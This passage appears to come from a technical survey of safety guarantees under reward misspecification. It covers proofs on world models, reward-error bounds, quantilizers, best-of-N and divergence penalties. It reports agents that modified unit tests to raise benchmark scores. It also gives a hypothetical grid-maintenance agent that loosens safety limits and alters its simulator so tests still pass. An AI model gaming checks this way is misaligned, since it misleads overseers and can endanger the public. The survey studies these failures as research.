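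The proof can apply to each output before release rather than to the AI's internal workings, so the AI can remain a black box as long as the system blocks every output without a valid proof. This avoids the search over all inputs that makes network verification hard. Finding a proof may still be difficult, but a program of only a few hundred lines can check one. The system also blocks useful outputs that lack a proof, so a car's controller, for example, needs a safe fallback for when this happens.

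Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. They suggest approving the system only for limited periods and monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong.

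One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Proponents of world models reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. For human behaviour, a model can list possible actions without assigning probabilities, and the safety guarantee must then hold for all of them. Proponents also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Every safety method also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

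The last reply is strong, but the argument from dangerous plans is not enough for the programme. A verifier has to account for all harmful effects of every output it approves, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan. The attacker's model may also be inside a network that nobody can inspect, which is close to the weak end of the scale. Requiring a proof to cover all possible human actions can also make it impossible, because some human response to almost any useful output would lead to harm.

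Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

A separate objection is that the specification may be wrong. Nobody has a formula for harmful advice, and a proof based on a flawed substitute guarantees only that the system satisfies the substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. They also point to tasks with simple specifications, such as building a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. These replies make a good case for starting with narrow tasks, but they don't solve the problem for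 a general assistant.

The programme is at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a priority but notes that models with formal guarantees, such as sound abstractions of physical laws, are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a version of it that can be formally analysed. It cites methods that learn models with measurable error as evidence that this is feasible, but presents the combined system as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and cautions that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in memory, evaluation or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

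### Frontier models

No developer or researcher appears to have published a bound on harmful behaviour that holds for every input to a deployed frontier language model. Methods for estimating low probabilities give estimates for stated inputs or scenarios, not upper bounds, and proofs about large networks mostly concern small changes to given images. UK AISI describes its safety arguments as far from ready even for the weaker aim of honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. One obstacle is that in some versions of debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, refuting a dishonest argument can take exponentially more work than making it.

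For the model itself, a developer can today establish only a sampling bound, for a stated distribution of prompts and a stated way of recognising failure. Stronger guarantees are possible for components around the model. Dalrymple and colleagues list secure logins, remote shutdown switches and chips that work only in permitted locations as near-term targets. A login system with a valid proof would refuse a wrong password whatever text the model sent, provided the hardware behaved as the proof assumes.

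## How an error in the objective becomes a loss in performance

The bounds so far apply to the stated objective. If that objective is a proxy, a policy with a proven bound can still do badly on the true objective. How badly it does depends on where the two objectives differ.

### A small error everywhere

Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε for every state and action. Write J for a policy's true value and Ĵ for its proxy value, both as average reward per step, which is the discounted total times 1 − γ. Each is an average over the same occupancy measure, so J and Ĵ differ by at most ε for any policy. If π* is the best policy on the true objective and π̂ the best on the proxy, then

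J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε per step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the total loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. If training stops δ short of the best proxy value, the loss per step is at most 2ε + δ, so adding 2ε to a bound on the proxy loss gives a bound on the true loss.

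No smaller bound holds in general. For example, if two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, a proxy that underrates the first by 0.05 and overrates the second by 0.05 scores both at 0.55. The policy may then pick the worse action and lose 0.1, which is twice the error in each score.

The loss is at most the average amount by which the proxy underrates the states and actions that π* visits, plus the average amount by which it overrates those that π̂ visits. Errors elsewhere don't affect this bound, so the proof doesn't need the error to be small everywhere. But nobody knows before training which states and actions π̂ will visit, and training pushes π̂ towards those the proxy overrates.

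### A small error on average

Fitting a reward model to examples controls its average error on those examples. Suppose the examples come from a reference policy that picks action c once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores c at 1, but c's true value is 0. Every other action has a true value of 0.9, and the model scores it correctly. The model's average error is 0.0001. A policy that maximises the model's score always picks c and loses 0.9 relative to the best action, while the reference policy loses almost nothing.

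The coverage coefficient κ explains the jump. It is 10,000 for the policy that always picks c, so an average error of 0.0001 on the data can become an error of 1 under that policy. Testing the reward model on new examples from the same source would probably not reveal the problem, since a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no instance of c.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) calls this an "error-regret mismatch". The paper measures error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. It calls a data distribution D safe, for a given error ε and loss L, if optimising any reward model with average error at most ε under D gives a loss below L.

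Every distribution that gives some probability to each state and action is safe if ε is small enough. It suffices that

ε < (range of J / range of the true reward) · (smallest probability in D) · L / √2,

and this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. In the example, the ratio of ranges is 1 and the smallest probability is 0.0001, so keeping the loss below 10% requires an average error below 0.000007. With about 10^47 possible answers, as for ten tokens of text, the same guarantee would need an error below 10^−48.

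For any fixed ε, a distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a loss of at least L and D gives a total probability of less than ε to everything that policy visits. In that case, a reward model can give the highest true reward to everything the policy visits and be exact everywhere else. The model's average error under D is below ε, and the policy is optimal under the model.

Better data cannot always fix this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely different states and actions, every data distribution is unsafe because none can give enough probability to all of them. For ε = 0.001, a thousand such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots come close to meeting this condition, because a harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji.

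### What regularisation changes

In practice, training often subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. With a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. This protects against c in some cases but not in others:

| Proxy score of c | Average error | λ | Probability of c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
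| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 86% | 0.77 |

The penalty alone gives no guarantee, as the last row shows. A larger overrating of c outweighs the penalty but hardly raises the average error, because c is rare.

For a broad class of penalties, Fluri and colleagues prove that if D gives some probability to everything and ε is small enough, the trained policy does better than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty. They also prove that for any fixed λ and ε, D is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to everything a worst possible policy visits. A stronger penalty changes how low that probability must be.

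They prove a similar result for RLHF, where the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If every prompt has a poor answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough, a reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly on average and still lead to a bad policy. In the example, only about one pair in 5,000 contains c, so even a very wrong score for c changes the average predicted probability by at most 0.0002.

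These theorems show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They also derive exact conditions for a distribution to be safe without a penalty, but checking these conditions requires the true reward function, which is usually unknown.

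### Distances that bound the loss

Average error can also mislead when no situation is rare. Doubling every reward creates a large error but changes no decision. Yet the best action can change when a reward shifts only from 0.001 to −0.001. A useful measure of distance between reward functions must ignore differences that do not affect the ranking of policies.

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, for some function Φ. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, which no policy can change. Moving reward between an action's possible next states also preserves the ranking, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by these changes and multiplication by a positive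 constant.

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between two reward functions. It removes potential shaping from both rewards and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that it bounds the return lost by optimizing one reward when performance is measured by the other.

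Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. One version works as follows:

1. Choose a policy and replace each reward with the advantage of that action under the policy. By the performance difference lemma, advantages determine every difference in value between policies.
2. Divide each table of advantages by its length, so that scale does not matter.
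3. Take half the distance between the two tables, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the guarantee covers any change of policy that the proxy prefers, whether or not training reaches an optimum. The true loss, as a share of the possible range, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. STARC distances also give a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a large distance means that some change the proxy prefers causes a substantial true loss. According to *STARC*, EPIC gives neither bound for this broader set of policy changes.

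In the example with action c, the two tables of advantages point in opposite directions, so the distance is at its maximum of 1, although the average error is only 0.0001. Now suppose there are 9,999 other actions, with true values spread evenly from 0.8 to 0.9 and correct proxy scores. The correlation across actions is 0.94 and the distance is 0.17, but optimising the proxy still selects c and loses the whole range. The constant in the guarantee must therefore be at least 6 here, and it tends to grow with the number of actions.

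These distances are easy to compute when both reward functions are known, as in a simulated benchmark, but in real use nobody has the true reward function. STARC also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, while EPIC avoids this but has a weaker guarantee. An estimate of the distance from a sample can still miss a rare error. In the example with 10,000 actions, a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss c and give an estimated distance of 0.

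### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They ask for a proxy with no such pair.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot cannot randomize which rooms it cleans.

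Randomised policies change this. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans the kitchen scores 0.6 on both objectives. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective. The worse policy therefore gets the higher proxy score.

A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because value is linear in the occupancy measure. Small changes to a policy can move its occupancy in every available direction, and outside these two cases some direction raises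 one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. But for any finite set of policies that do not all have the same occupancy, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward.

They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. Hackability follows from the theorem if a learned reward is never exactly right, but the claim about safety does not follow, because the definition ignores the size of the loss. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere is nearly always hackable, but optimising it loses at most 0.02 per step. The robot that fully optimises the two-room proxy still earns at least 2 out of 3. They also call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

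Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), also consider it too restrictive. Under their definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true value than the reference policy. The example with 10,000 actions meets this definition if the reference policy picks actions uniformly. That policy earns 0.85 on average, while the policy that maximises the proxy earns nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues add that in many realistic cases the proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in some states, which makes the 2ε bound useless.

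In experiments, such errors have led to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, wrote plausible proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions reports of more recent agents that modified unit tests, which check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. The score then no longer measures what the task was meant to achieve, but the reports do not show which error in training caused the behaviour.

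### Attributes that the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study proxies that leave out something people value. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention means the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

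Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system shifts attention gradually towards the two attributes in the proxy:

| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation first raises utility, then lowers it to below its starting level. The loss can be much greater if attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy ends at or below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is bounded, meaning that states far enough away in any direction are either infeasible or worse than that level.

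Diminishing returns make that condition plausible, but it can fail. If giving up one unit of an omitted attribute always yields one unit of an included attribute that is twice as valuable, optimising the proxy raises true utility indefinitely.

The model also assumes that the attributes compete for the same limited resources, that optimisation continues to the end, and that the proxy gives the omitted attributes no weight. The last assumption suits a click counter better than a reward model trained on people's overall judgements. In the table's example, optimising a proxy that gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight would result in a true utility of 19.0. With a tenth of their proper weight, the result would be 15.5, which is still below the starting point.

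Keeping the attributes the proxy omits at their initial values would remove the harm, but the system would have to avoid changing things nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain utility by revising the proxy at regular intervals.

### Means treated as ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A reward model that learns from such choices may reward eating vegetables instead of being healthy, even if health is the person's goal.

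Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm an error in the objective can do in a problem with three states. An agent usually waits in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state with reward −1. From there, it can stay or move to a goal state with a large reward, and then it returns to the common state.

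Suppose the goal is worth 20 and an attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the proxy scores the intermediate state above 0.2, staying there forever scores higher than completing the cycle. The agent then earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The 2ε bound still holds, because the proxy's error is at least 1.2 and the loss is 1.19. An error of 1.2 is large compared with the 0.19 per step that the best policy can earn, even though it is small compared with the goal's reward of 20.

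The paper defines conflation as a proxy that mixes the true reward with the value function, which includes expected future reward. With these numbers, giving the value function a 6.1% share of the proxy is enough to trap the agent. The share needed shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach.

Common methods of reward learning can produce this error. Suppose people compare single steps and take the expected future into account, but the algorithm assumes they judge only the immediate reward. With unlimited data that connect all the states, the algorithm then learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Comparisons of longer segments produce a mixture of the two. If people compared complete runs, this source of error would disappear because there would be no future left to anticipate, but few real tasks have such a clear end.

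The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. They also say their exact definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same authors, proves a more general result. In its setting, a designer specifies a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

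One example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The proxy objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This may cause a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly cause one, because nobody would accept its code.

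The theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if expected performance is to reach a safety threshold v:

bits ≥ (1/a) · [v · log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the best average true reward that an objective unrelated to the true one can achieve when a capable agent optimises it, plus half the standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and the attainability a is the highest of these chances. A small a raises the bound because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify many acceptable alternatives.

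With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the part in square brackets is 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the part in brackets measures how hard it is to identify some safe outcome, not the length of its full description. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits. So the bound is enormous only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainability is extremely low.

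Attainability depends on how well people's values generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since two logs of the grid's operation that differ by one character are almost certainly equally good. An extension of the theorem groups outcomes with the same reward and replaces *a* with the chance of reaching a group. If a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the requirement in the numerical example would fall from 4 billion bits to 8.

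Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes would not help much, but their calculation assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A group such as "a year without a blackout" may be easy to reach even if any exact record of that year is almost impossible to produce on purpose. But the group also includes years in which the agent disabled the safety limits, so its outcomes are not equally good. Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on how finely the true objective divides outcomes, and nobody has measured this for a real task.

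The theorem also requires a fixed objective and an agent that fully optimises it, and it does not cover feedback after deployment. Marklund and colleagues note that current systems typically run with frozen parameters after training and do not explicitly optimise an objective while in use, so the theorem does not directly describe the behaviour of these systems.

With less capable agents, even a poor proxy can be useful. Marklund and colleagues start from the policies that have the best expected value without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and limit the KL divergence from a random choice among them. They prove that if these policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive number of bits there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation at which the agent outperforms the random choice. This matches the content platform example, where partial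 optimisation raised true utility from 16 to 20 before further optimisation lowered it. The theorem does not show how to find such a proxy and level, or how large the gain is.

### Choosing well without an accurate reward

A learner can sometimes make good choices without an accurate reward function. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that draws several answers from a reference policy, each either good or bad, and has to select a good one. It is trained on prompts with sets of labelled answers.

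Suppose the possible answers to each prompt are numbered from 1 to 101. All answers up to a hidden cutoff are good, and the rest are bad. The cutoff varies unpredictably between prompts, and the reference policy gives the last good answer or the first bad one, each with probability one half.

A learner that first fits a good-or-bad reward cannot predict the cutoff for a new prompt, so its labels can separate the last good answer from the first bad one only by luck. Given both answers, if it picks the one with the higher learned reward and breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly at most 50.5% of the time, averaged over cutoffs. A learner that compares the two answers directly can always pick the lower number, which is never worse.

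Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a general method. The learner trains a comparator to tell which of two answers is good when exactly one is. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates, gives the winner of each comparison a point, and returns an answer with the most points. If the comparator correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad answer, each good answer beats all the bad ones, while a bad answer can beat only other bad ones. An answer with the most points must then be good, however the comparator judges pairs of equal quality.

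The alignment dimension measures how hard the comparator is to learn. It is the largest number of answer pairs for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of winners, where a winner is the only good answer in its pair. In the numbered example it is 0, because a higher number can never be good when a lower one is bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that reliable selection is learnable from a finite amount of data if and only if this dimension is finite.

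If the reference policy gives a good answer at least 10% of the time and the tolerated error rate is 1%, the method needs 53 candidates for each prompt. With an alignment dimension of 10 and a 5% chance that training fails, it needs on the order of 4 million training prompts, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The failure in the example comes partly from using only two reward levels. Choosing by a score that falls steadily as the number rises would give the correct choice every time, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards can always replace the tournament. Pessimism also works in this example, but they construct another in which a pessimistic learner rejects every candidate.

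The theorem assumes that the labels reflect the true objective and that the true reward belongs to a known class. These assumptions fit mathematics problems with an automatic checker better than general advice, where people usually give preferences between answers and may disagree. The method also chooses only among answers that the reference policy produces. The reference policy gives an answer like c once in 10,000 times, so with 53 candidates, such an answer is among them for only about 0.5% of prompts.

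## Limiting departure from a reference policy when the objective may be wrong

Optimising a proxy tends to favour rare actions that the proxy overrates. One safeguard is to limit how far the new policy departs from a reference policy.

### The shared inequality

Let Δ be the size of the proxy's error at a given state and action, and let w be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference's. The new policy's expected error is the average of w·Δ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square of w times the root-mean-square of Δ. Chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)², and w averages 1, so the average of w² is 1 + χ². Hence

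expected error under the new policy ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²),

where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference. Mathematicians call this step a change of measure, because it turns an average under one policy into an average under another.

The bound is tight in the earlier example, where the reference takes action c once in 10,000 times and the proxy's only error is to score c at 1 instead of 0, so ε = √0.0001 = 0.01. For a policy that always takes c, 1 + χ² = 10,000, so the bound is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which equals the actual error.

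A limit of χ² = 3 lowers the bound to 0.02, and no policy within that limit can take c more than 1.7% of the time. The limit also restricts improvement, because it applies equally to an excellent action that the reference takes once in 10,000 times.

To bound the loss against a comparator, add the possible errors for both policies:

loss ≤ proxy shortfall + ε · [√(1 + χ² of comparator) + √(1 + χ² of new policy)].

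If ε is 0.01, the comparator has χ² = 8, and the new policy has χ² = 3, the loss is at most 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, provided the new policy's proxy score is at least as high as the comparator's.

When the comparator is the reference policy, any constant error in the proxy cancels out. The true gain is then at least the proxy gain minus σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference.

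### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) proposed sampling from high-scoring actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each action in the same situation. It ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities.

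No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. For any non-negative cost, including one that nobody has written down,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base.

With q = 0.01, the probability of c rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, while a policy that maximises the proxy always takes c. The loss in proxy score can be small. For example, if the base's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top 1% average 0.995.

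A policy that satisfies this cost bound for every possible cost function cannot raise any action's probability above the reference policy's by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all such policies because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions by the full factor.

The guarantee depends on a safe base policy. With q = 0.01, the base policy's expected harm must be at most 1/100 of the level people can tolerate. If one in 10,000 of its actions causes a disaster, the quantilizer may cause a disaster in one of every 100 choices. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could then be as high as 63%, compared with 1% for the base policy. If 1% of the base policy's actions are disastrous, the quantilizer could cause a disaster every time without violating the bound.

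Applying a quantilizer to each decision separately weakens the bound as tasks get longer. With q = 0.01 and ten decisions, this can multiply the probability of a particular run by 100^10. To keep the factor at 100, the quantilizer must choose among complete plans, so the base distribution must be a safe source of complete plans.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to use a reward model without retraining the policy. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

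Each draw produces a given answer with the same probability as the reference policy, so best-of-N can raise that probability by at most a factor of N. Therefore, 1 + χ² is at most N and the expected error is at most ε√N. Drawing more candidates increases the chance of including a good answer, but also of including one whose proxy score is far too high.

For example, suppose the reference policy usually gives an answer worth 0.5, gives an excellent answer worth 0.9 in 1% of cases, and gives the answer c in one case out of 10,000. The proxy scores every answer correctly except c.

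| N | Chance of returning c | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| 380 | 3.7% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |

The expected proxy score rises all the way down the table, so it gives no warning of the fall in true value.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general bound. Let R be the largest possible reward and C the comparator's value of 1 + χ². Up to a constant factor, and for N at least of order C · ln(R/ε), the loss is at most

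R · C · ln(R/ε) / N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises without limit. In some constructed problems, the loss does grow in proportion to ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Even with the best N, the loss of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a loss below ¼ε√C on every problem, but a better method comes within a constant factor of this limit. For ε = 0.001 and a small C, ignoring constants, the rate is roughly 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the better method. Best-of-N comes close to the better rate if N is well chosen and the comparator never raises any answer's probability by a large factor.

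### A pessimistic alternative

The better method that Huang and colleagues designed separates the amount of computation from the degree of caution. A setting β controls caution.

1. The program draws N answers from the reference policy and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold h at which (score − h)/β, counted as zero when negative, averages 1 over the draws.
3. It goes through a set of draws in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to that quantity.
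4. It returns the first accepted answer, or one further draw from the reference if it accepts none.

With enough draws, this closely approximates the policy that maximises expected proxy score minus (β/2)·χ². The method is pessimistic in the offline-learning sense because it allows for larger errors on answers the reference policy rarely gives.

In the example with β = 0.004, the program returns c 1.2% of the time and earns 0.89 on average. More draws do not change these figures. Setting β too low can still ruin the result. If β is 0.00001 or less, the program always returns c, given enough draws.

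The general bound on the loss is, up to a constant factor,

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

This holds for every N above a certain size. The best β is ε/√C, which depends on two quantities that designers seldom know. The method also needs more draws, on the order of 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 draws instead of 100. Huang and colleagues proved that no method in their setting can reach the optimal loss with substantially fewer than 1/ε draws.

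They tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on primary-school mathematics problems. With up to 8,192 draws and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic method, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

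Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but kept N fixed. They suggest that theory predicts best-of-N will do well when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and that grading whole proofs might separate the methods more clearly.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), whereas a chi-squared penalty uses a factor that grows linearly with the score. The next table compares the methods on the same example, each at its best setting.

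| Method | Setting | Chance of c | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | λ = 0.052 | 6.1% | 0.83 |
| Best-of-N | N = 380 | 3.7% | 0.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.004 | 1.2% | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.89 |

The proxy scores c only 0.1 higher than an excellent answer. The KL penalty turns this difference into a factor of almost 7 in favour of c, compared with 1.25 for the chi-squared penalty. The ranking of the methods depends on the example, and finding the best settings requires knowing about c.

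KL divergence has its own change-of-measure inequality. For any positive λ,

expected error under the new policy ≤ λ · KL + λ · ln(average of e^(Δ/λ) under the reference).

The exponential makes this bound much more sensitive to rare, large errors than the chi-squared inequality, which needs only the mean squared error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, the exponential average is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

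*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that when a proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, with almost no gain in true value. A better proof would therefore not remove the problem.

Suppose the proxy overrates one answer by a million, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability 10^−18. A policy that gives it with probability 0.001 and otherwise copies the reference gains 1,000 in expected proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.034, but its χ² divergence is 10^12. A policy with χ² divergence no higher than 0.034 could gain at most 0.0002 from the same error.

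A strict limit on KL still prevents large harm if true rewards are bounded. For example, a KL limit of 0.034 allows the expected true reward to fall by at most 13% of its range. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a high enough proxy score can outweigh it. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in open reward models were consistent with light tails, so their theorem describes a risk for other reward sources and does not explain known failures of those models.

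Chi-squared penalties give no guarantee if the mean squared error is infinite. For rewards with a bounded range R, though, they can require less computation than KL penalties. Sampling from the penalised policy by accepting and rejecting reference answers may take on the order of e^(R/β) draws with KL but only about R/β with chi-squared. For R/β = 20, that is about 485 million draws compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

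### Proxies correlated with the true objective

Designers often choose a proxy because it goes up and down with the true objective in familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* turns this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions the reference visits. Measure gains over the reference in standard deviations of each reward under the reference, and let g be the new policy's proxy gain. Then

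true gain ≥ (1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the policy that does best under the worst true reward with correlation r. They derive

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The normalised true reward is the sum of r times the proxy and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. A proxy gain of g contributes r·g to the true reward. A departure of size χ² could lower the remainder by up to √χ², but producing the proxy gain accounts for g² of the departure, so the remainder can fall by at most √(χ² − g²). The change in true reward is therefore at least r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²). Some reward with correlation r attains this minimum, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

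With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gains are:

| χ² | *Correlated Proxies* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.12 | −1.00 |

Both bounds are positive exactly when χ² is below g²/(1 − r²), so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. The max-min bound is tighter than the older one and may rank policies differently.

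Neither bound ensures that training can find an improvement. For any r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs problems in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, yet the lower bound is never positive. If the new policy visits states that the reference never reaches, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

### Tests in five environments

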